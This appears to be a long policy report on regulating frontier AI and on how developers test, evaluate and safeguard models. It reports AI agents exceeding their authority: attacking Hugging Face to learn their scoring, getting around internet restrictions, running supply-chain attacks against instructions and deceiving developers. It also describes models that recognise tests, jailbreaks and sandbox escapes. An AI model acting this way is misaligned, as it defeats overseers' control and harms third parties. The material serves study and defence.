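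Dalrymple's estimates show how far one expert's judgement can move. In 2022 he put the chance of AI catastrophe at more than 70%. By July 2026, after leaving ARIA, he put it below 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026). He changed his mind largely because newer models gave wiser answers to his questions, which is evidence he admits he can't pass on to anyone else.

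However, even 5% is far above the 0.28% threshold, so the change in p makes little difference to anyone who accepts the large L. Dalrymple's views on s matter more. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a coordinated slowdown was no longer feasible, partly because China is trying to make its own advanced chips. On his view, a rule that depended on such a slowdown would prevent almost nothing, whatever the risk. He still thinks countries could agree to restrict misuse.

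Governments can avoid some of this dispute by choosing cheap measures. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein does not require a full cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, only that regulators choose the least costly way to meet their aims. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, which they think would help however AI develops. When the cost C is that small, regulators don't need a precise estimate of the probability p. Precise numbers matter for expensive rules such as a ban on training, where the critics are right that the inequality can't settle the question.

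### The poor record of AI forecasts

One objection to a 2029 deadline is that people have been wrong about AI dates for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), finds that the field has no resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities to trust, and no independent checks on its most influential models. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some gap makes sense because employers take time to adopt machines, but 69 years is a very long delay if the machines already do the work better.

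Unreliable forecasts are a reason to start earlier, though, because they widen the range of plausible dates in both directions. If Ord were confident that his 2038 median was within two years of the right date, he could wait until 2033 to start a three-year programme. He doesn't trust any forecast that much, so he needs to plan for 2029.

Forecasters also sometimes underestimate how fast AI will improve. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives an example from Dalrymple's safety programme. ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could use the programme's mathematical safety tools. But every frontier model over the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and he concluded that general models would soon acquire many of the abilities he wanted to pay for. ARIA cancelled the selection of a team shortly before applications closed.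 It changed its plan in a few conversations, which a legislature can't do.

The objection is stronger against a law that names a year. If restrictions began automatically on 1 January 2029, they might take effect after dangerous systems had already appeared, or burden harmless ones. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts the way military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

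They also need more than one scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Britain, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for spread by people without symptoms, so they worked badly against Covid-19. Preparing only for a sudden arrival of human-level AI in 2029 could fail in the same way.

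### Rules that measure the wrong thing

Legislators who write rules before they understand a danger may regulate whatever is easiest to count. With AI, that has mostly been the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order on AI used 10²⁶. Counting operations is convenient because a company can estimate the total before training starts. But risk rises gradually, without a jump at either threshold.

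*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the thresholds also leave out inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it after training. A model below the threshold can often do much better if its user runs it for longer on each problem.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. If the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability halves every nine months, roughly the pace Cunningham and colleagues estimated from past progress, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. A threshold set at 10²⁶ would then no longer cover models as capable as those it was written to cover.

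Amodei says Anthropic has had this problem with its own safety policy. He thinks a company following a rigid list of requirements for future models could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. Because laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies, Anthropic at first supported only laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. These disclosures were meant to give legislators evidence for writing better-aimed rules later.

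By June 2026 he thought the time for binding rules had come, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could threaten banks and infrastructure. He compared the rules he wanted to those for aircraft. Under them, qualified outsiders would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

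Amodei's plan still starts with a computing threshold, but uses it only to decide which models need testing. *Beyond Training* accepts thresholds as a first screen. Limiting the threshold to this role is a good answer to most of the objection, provided regulators can lower it as training becomes more efficient.

Amodei's timetable is harder to defend. He would leave stricter measures until AI looks more like nuclear material than aircraft, because he doesn't want lawmakers to "get ahead of ourselves". But he also says Congress can take several years to act, and that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" may be only a year or two away. By those estimates, a law that Congress starts writing once the greater danger is visible could come too late. He does want governments to prepare to respond faster, and later in 2026 he went further, proposing checks before training and internal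 use.

### Incumbents and concentrated power

Large AI companies can afford lawyers and outside testers more easily than small ones, so safety rules may protect them from competition. Amodei runs one of these companies, which is a reason to look closely at the rules he proposes. Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences and to bans on publishing model weights because they may reduce competition. They add that a market with few models is also less safe, because a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

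A threshold can exempt most small firms, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes as one of the usual purposes of thresholds. A rule that begins at 10²⁶ operations affects only companies that can pay for enormous training runs. But a small company about to catch up with the leaders would have to pay for the tests just as it began to compete, and public funding for testing would help. Rules against publishing weights also stop small firms from building on other companies' models, and exempting small developers wouldn't change that.

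Governments can also use a predicted emergency as an excuse to take more power than they need. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a forecast of superintelligence by 2029 is such a belief. They expect enforcement to become more intrusive over time, because the authorities would have to watch more computers as training gets cheaper.

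Amodei shares some of this concern. He would let the government block models only because of his four dangers, with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He also argues that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust entirely to either governments or companies. This is the best reply to the objection, since even without rules, power can become concentrated in the companies that own the models. But a government that can delay a company's main product has influence over that company, even if the law lists only four grounds for delay. A lot would depend on whether the testers were independent and whether courts could overturn a decision quickly.

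### Rules that wait for a capability

Conditional rules take effect when tests show that a model has a specified ability, so nobody has to pick a year. Many AI companies already have policies of this kind, called if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer must strengthen its security, restrict the model's use and monitor it in real time if the model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction. Mengesha and colleagues compare these commitments to tripwires because they set out who must act and how, without anyone having to predict when.

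People who expect human-level AI in 2027 can support the same conditional rule as people who expect it in 2050, because the rule imposes little burden if the ability never appears. Such a rule also addresses much of the complaint about restricting freedom based on a forecast.

A rule that takes effect when a model reaches a certain ability works only if somebody notices the ability in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show the models had crossed a threshold. A rule has to specify what happens in such cases. If it requires proof that the model is dangerous, the developer can carry on while the tests are inconclusive.

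The developer's policy also has to cover the chosen ability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models from April 2026 on a simulated attack on a computer network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classed its cyber ability as "High" and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so it didn't require any precautions, though the company remained free to take them. A common rule requiring stronger safeguards after any success on this test would have applied to both models.

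Even a common threshold would not determine every release decision. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that two equally capable models may need different treatment, for example if attackers can already get similar help elsewhere or if defenders can put one of the models to use faster.

Conditional rules also need lead time, because the trigger has to come early enough for the safeguards to be in place before AI becomes dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete 2,000-hour tasks half the time, and that the length of task it can complete at that rate doubles every four months. A trigger at 250 hours is three doublings earlier and gives a year's warning. Three years' warning requires nine doublings, which puts the trigger at about four hours. Models were already well past that level by February 2026.

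So a conditional rule works only if most of the slow preparation happens before the trigger. Passing the law, training testers and giving an agency the power to stop a model could all have a deadline well before 2029, while the expensive restrictions would take effect only once there is evidence for them. If a safeguard takes six months to switch on instead of three years, the trigger in the example can rise to about 700 hours, and far fewer harmless models will set it off.

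Regulators would also have to check often. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, and warn that annual reviews would be too slow if powerful AI came in the late 2020s. Anthropic measures something different, the share of research that Claude leads, but that share rose to about a quarter within six months, and an annual review could have missed the whole rise.

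Governments have done little of this preparation. For a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues imagined a range of AI crises and asked which powers and skills a government would need. In one example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented computers. Somebody has to detect it, an agency has to be responsible, and the law has to let that agency order the computers shut down. They judged that in the vast majority of cases, a government could not produce what it needed in time without preparing first. They assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities, with no more than two ratings each, so they treat the results as illustrative.

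Countries without frontier developers have the same work to do. In *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, Rosman (2026) urges South Africa to build its own capacity to evaluate AI and to test its economic policies against rapid automation. Without that capacity, a government would have to rely on foreign companies to tell it when a trigger had been reached.

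## How can a developer show that a system is safe enough to deploy?

At present, developers mostly judge for themselves whether a model has become dangerous. They identify a threat and set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. Then they test the model and choose safeguards. Some also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders may check the work before the company decides whether to deploy. A developer's published policy for this process is called its safety framework.

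### The procedure in one case

OpenAI went through most of these steps in July 2025 with ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a customer's behalf. The threat was that it might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A model reaches the threshold OpenAI calls "High" if it could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", as quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

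Nobody can measure that directly without running a dangerous experiment, so testers used indirect measures. The product answered four of ten hard biology questions correctly, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. In a test about acquiring a pathogen, it could get past an error that had tended to stop earlier models. Experts thought it could help users substantially, particularly those with laboratory experience.

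These results didn't prove that the product had crossed the threshold, because ten questions are very few and people with laboratory experience aren't novices. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence but would treat the product as High anyway. One of its safeguards was to scrutinize every biology prompt more closely before the product answered.

The product may have been below the threshold. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 chatbots gave beginners no measurable advantage in the laboratory. The results came out seven months after the launch, so OpenAI had to decide without them. When a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, wrongly assuming that it has would mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists, which is much less harmful than wrongly assuming that it hasn't.

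### What goes into a safety case

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems have used them since.

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model with a dangerous amount of virology knowledge, and claims that this won't meaningfully help a novice make a weapon. The developer might argue that a novice needs at least 20 detailed answers, that a filter blocks most harmful requests, and that staff close an account after the first blocked request. The evidence would include how often skilled testers got past the filter, how quickly staff closed their accounts, and whether the testers could open new ones.

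The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. If the argument is wrong, the claim could be false even though every measurement in the safety case is accurate. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests. If each request had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance of getting 20 answers in a row would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. But a phrasing that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again, so the true chance is close to the chance of finding one such phrasing, which may be quite high.

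Feakins and colleagues complain that some safety cases for AI omit the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In one published framework, the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" is supported only by evidence.

The evidence can also be wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report by the security blog rud.is, says that Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons but still rated it no higher than "low". Any safety case that assumed complete filtering during those months was mistaken.

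Feakins and colleagues' larger objection is that developers start too late. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Most safety cases for AI consider only whether a finished model is safe to release, and developers conclude that it is if they can't find a problem. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test flights ended without a crash. A fuller safety case for AI would cover decisions such as whether to change the training so that the model learns less about weapons, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

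A safety case should begin during development, because staff may use a model for months before its release, and a case written for the release can't cover that period. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because nobody can yet calculate how a training decision will change a model's behaviour the way an engineer can calculate how far a wing will bend. Evidence from development will therefore prove less than it does in aviation, and developers will still have to rely heavily on tests.

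Greenblatt is sceptical of safety cases altogether. He thinks they make developers reason worse, and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a proper safety case collect evidence of risk throughout development. That answers the objection in principle, but a company that needs an argument for safety in time for a launch has an obvious temptation to look only for supporting evidence.

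### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees none, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5% is implausible. The largest plausible p therefore satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore:

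**p ≈ 3/n**

After 300 trials without a failure, a developer can say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the developer needs 4.7 million trials in total.

Running three million tests is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark, but much harder for agents that work for hours. Three million eight-hour tasks would take about 2,700 years of running time, spread over however many copies the developer could afford. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because a service that handled 100 million requests a day would still fail about a hundred times a day.

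Engineers often reduce the number of trials needed by combining several safeguards. If 3,000 trials without a failure show that one safeguard fails less than once in a thousand times, and another 3,000 show the same for a second, the two together should fail less than once in a million, provided they fail independently. Testing the combination directly would take three million trials instead of 6,000. But a prompt that gets past a filter may also get past the monitor behind it, especially if the developer built both from the same model.

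The trials may not be independent either. The agents in OpenAI's July test were supposed to work separately, but they coordinated, so counting each one as an independent trial would have been badly misleading. Attackers cause a similar problem because they keep trying until something works and then tell others, rather than sending random requests.

A developer can avoid much of this by showing that a model can't cause the harm. If a model can't break into a well-defended network even when it tries, the developer doesn't need to know how often it would try. But this argument stops working as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models score too well for the tests to be informative. As rud.is notes, the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in August, but with noticeably less conviction. Once a model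 can cause harm, the developer needs evidence about whether it would.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained o3 to consider rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction, before it acted. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

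The researchers also looked for signs that models recognised the tests. During training, the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning showed this rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions less common and that being unaware of it made them more common. They could not rule out that recognition explained part of the improvement.

Models' ability to recognise tests has since become a practical obstacle to evaluating them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the document it published with the model, describes Apollo's preliminary tests of an early version. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

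Reading the model's reasoning helps to some extent. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading. But a model can recognise a test without writing so, and 20.6% may therefore underestimate how often models recognise tests. The method also depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting how the model reached its answer.

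Models don't always behave better when they detect that they are being tested. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how their work would be scored. A test can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use.

### How three safety frameworks differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all link capability thresholds to safeguards, but their thresholds differ. The table uses Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's framework may soon change. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

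| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI |
| Threshold for AI research | AI could replace the whole research staff, or doubles the pace of progress | "High": like giving each researcher a capable mid-career engineer. "Critical": a superhuman researcher, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time | AI substantially accelerates progress, or could replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
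| What follows | Fixed protections for weapons risks, disclosure for sabotage, progress towards published goals for research | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | A safety case before release, and before large-scale internal use for the research thresholds |

A company whose research had doubled in speed because of AI would meet Anthropic's research threshold and probably Google DeepMind's, depending on what "substantially" means. It would be well short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI treats as Critical, though it might have passed OpenAI's lower threshold much earlier. So when a company announces that it is below its own threshold, the public can't use that to compare it with its competitors.

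The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ, and Anthropic has weakened some of its own. Its earlier policy was to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because an executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

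*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by somebody at Anthropic, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if others didn't make similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, but it also means that outsiders should never have relied much on the promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists some commitments that don't depend on competitors, such as filters, access controls and security for models that reach the chemical and biological thresholds.

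An earlier revision had caused a similar dispute. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define each level of risk before it reached the one below. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections without publishing the detailed warning signs it had promised for Level 4. Anthropic answered that it had replaced that commitment in October 2024 and that its current policy contained capability thresholds for Level 4.

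In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, predicts that companies will follow the purpose of their thresholds more than the wording. He expects a company to find a way round a threshold if the model that crosses it seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically hasn't. OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT Agent is closer to the second case. Mowshowitz would still prefer companies to honour thresholds that seem misplaced. A company under commercial pressure is badly placed to judge which of its own rules don't matter.

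### Following one threshold through 2026

Anthropic spent most of 2026 close to its threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the part that concerns the pace of progress. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline rate, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

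In February, Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with the conclusion but not with Anthropic's case for it. METR found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also found that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

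In August Anthropic said that it had not met the threshold because leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. METR read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

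The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind, so whether the threshold had been crossed depended more on judgement than on measurement. Judgements differed even within METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought after reading her colleagues' wider study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

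Anthropic changed its position in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

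One day earlier it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said the model probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The amended filing also set the price range for the shares at $70 to $78, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of such a filing, but nobody can easily enforce a voluntary safety policy, which may be why the news appeared first in the filing.

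Anthropic was right to take expectations into account. Test scores show an acceleration only after the research behind the new models is finished, and by then a safeguard against faster research is late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectations, because it did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, and it had removed its forecasts for future models from METR's public report.

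GovAI explains that if Anthropic meets the threshold, it must pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety aims. These goals include better security and closer records of how it develops AI. Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop anything. On 10 November the company was still "evaluating the implications".

### Reviewers from outside

METR could correct Anthropic's account only because Anthropic had let it see private material. Embedded evaluators would have such access permanently, nearly as much as an employee has. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said METR's autumn study was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised, but he called the study a good illustration of why they would be useful.

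METR's access to Anthropic's internal material has grown in stages. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received the unredacted report on whether Anthropic's models might commit sabotage, a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold. For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a version in February and a revision in March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. Later that spring, one of METR's researchers spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors AI agents, according to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Such access matters because a reviewer who only reads documents can find errors like a miscounted survey answer, but can't find a weakness that nobody at the company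 has noticed.

Independence is harder to arrange than access. METR needs the companies' permission to do this work, and a company could choose a friendlier evaluator next time. Amodei has named METR as a suitable embedded evaluator, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so METR could lose a chance at that role by offending Anthropic. It has still criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which is good evidence about its character, but an evaluation system should also work with evaluators who are less willing to offend.

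Companies also control what evaluators may publish. In its spring assessment of four developers, METR could state that, except where noted, no redactions had removed information important to its conclusions. In November, it had to state the opposite about its study of Anthropic. Readers of both reports at least know how much they are taking on trust. Evaluators should always have the right to make such a statement, even when a company has good reasons for secrecy.

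Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress obtain the full November report, by subpoena if necessary. Someone other than the company and its chosen reviewer could then examine the evidence without a public release that competitors could use as a guide, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted only that "Dario is right". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that the evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing down that Anthropic will adopt alone.

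### A release that OpenAI cancelled

After the tests and reviews, the company still decides whether to deploy, and it usually has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI nevertheless shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, relaying The Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model had sometimes done things it was not authorised to do.

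Tests are better at showing that a system should not be deployed than at showing that it is safe enough, because a failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model exceeds its instructions in 5% of runs, 60 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it happen, whereas showing that it almost never happens could take millions. Whether the model recognizes that it is being tested also matters less when the model fails, because it has still misbehaved.

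OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful that month. The Hugging Face attack was recent, and in September OpenAI had stopped a training run after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Without these incidents, OpenAI might have judged the same result differently.

A company can also withhold models even if no test has failed, as Anthropic did when it paused its own frontier releases. In either case, withholding a model from release does not by itself stop the company's own staff from using it. An agent that exceeds its authority is probably more dangerous inside the company than in a customer's account, because it often has more access there.

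## What safeguards would surround a human-level system once it is in use?

No human-level system is in use yet, so the best guide to safeguarding one is how companies handle their strongest current models. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

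OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safeguards against two dangers. A customer might use the model to attack somebody, or the model might do damage that nobody asked for. Many safeguards address only one of these dangers. Checking customers' identities, for example, does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions while working for an honest customer.

### Training the model and looking inside it

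Alignment training is meant to stop a model from doing harm on its own initiative. The developer trains it on examples of how its rules apply and penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during practice tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the primary way to prevent such harm, with monitoring as an extra layer.

The training seems to have helped. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as disclosing data or making unauthorised purchases, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When a barrier such as an access-denied message blocked a task, Astra looked for a way around it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards, but 19% is still high for a system that is supposed to work unsupervised.

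Good behaviour in one test may not carry over to another. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. The model Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while another model, Astra, never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Such an attack puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Astra also invented identities to deceive developers. OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for the institute's test, 60 of 499 runs (12%), but the two figures may come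 from different versions of the test.

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this behaviour, and Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs that it was in a simulation. Part of the gap between the models may also reflect skill, since a model that is worse at hacking completes fewer attacks. Even so, anyone relying on OpenAI's result alone would have concluded that Astra stays within its limits.

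AI may be able to do some of the work of fixing alignment failures. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which automated researchers reduced ten such failures. If that works more widely, alignment research could keep up better as models improve faster. Someone would still have to check that the failures were gone and not just harder to find.

Developers can also inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. OpenAI trains small programs to recognise activation patterns that tend to come before harmful output. When one detects such a pattern, the system stops sending text to the user until a second check decides whether the content is harmful. This could catch danger that isn't apparent from the model's words. But each program recognises only the kinds of pattern it has learned, and OpenAI has to train new ones for every model. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's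 aims from its activations.

### Refusals and filters

Refusal training and filters mainly protect against misuse. OpenAI's filters start with a fast program that picks out conversations about biology or hacking. A slower model then checks those conversations and blocks dangerous answers.

Some users will find a jailbreak, which is wording that defeats these protections. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government release from December 2025, says that the institute's testers could bypass the safeguards on every system they tried. However, the time needed to find a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of request rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. That much expert work would discourage many amateurs but not a state or a criminal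 group, and an amateur may be able to use a jailbreak that someone else has published.

Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using requests it had sorted into harmful and harmless. Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for Sol, so about half as many got through. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 1% for Sol. Such refusals mostly affect biologists whose work resembles weapons research, some of whom are trying to prevent epidemics.

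### Access in stages

A developer can avoid some of this trade-off by giving different customers different versions. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that some cybersecurity customers got Astra first, that other paying customers were to follow, and that people on the free or cheapest plans were to get no access.

OpenAI also lets vetted defenders apply for looser safeguards under a programme called Daybreak Blue. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for code showing that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Defenders need such code to decide which flaws to fix first, but it would also help an attacker. OpenAI therefore requires individual members to turn on stronger account security, and still blocks most of the more dangerous requests.

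Staged access fails if the company approves the wrong person or somebody steals an approved account. The head start it gives defenders also lasts only until a competitor releases a similarly capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, succeeded at 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, which The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, but Anthropic's decision could not prevent a model with similar hacking ability from coming into use.

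### Limits on tools and permissions

An operator can also limit what a system can access. The operator might let an agent read company accounts but not move money, or let it write programs on a computer with no internet connection. These limits work whatever the model's aims are, as long as it can't bypass them.

Keeping agents isolated is becoming harder. OpenAI tested its models on 22 challenges built around flaws in the kinds of software that help isolate agents. Astra broke through in 10 of them, and Sol in one. Breaking through did not amount to escaping, because OpenAI puts further barriers behind this software, but an outer barrier that contained Sol may not contain its successors.

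Operators sometimes grant too much access themselves. In one of AISI's own tests in July, agents attacked real targets on the internet, and the programmer Simon Willison points out that AISI had given them internet access on purpose. Clear instructions can greatly reduce attacks. In the simulation described in OpenAI's system card, Astra's attack rate fell from 12% to 0.4% when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows it, so it can't replace physically disconnecting the system from the internet.

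Another option is to require a person's approval before an agent takes important actions. In OpenAI's office simulations, giving Sol a policy on when to ask reduced unauthorised transactions from 38% to 7.4%. Approval helps only if somebody considers the request. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked permission to attack, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes went ahead. In its reasoning, it sometimes recognised that the reply was automated.

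These limits also conflict with the reason for buying a human-level system. A company that buys one to run its accounts will tire of approving every payment and be tempted to approve them all in advance.

### Monitoring, and why it is getting harder

Monitoring is meant to catch harm that the earlier safeguards miss. For Astra, a separate AI system reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and can pause or end the conversation if it detects serious misbehaviour. This monitor runs while the agent works and does not hold up each action, so some damage can happen before it steps in.

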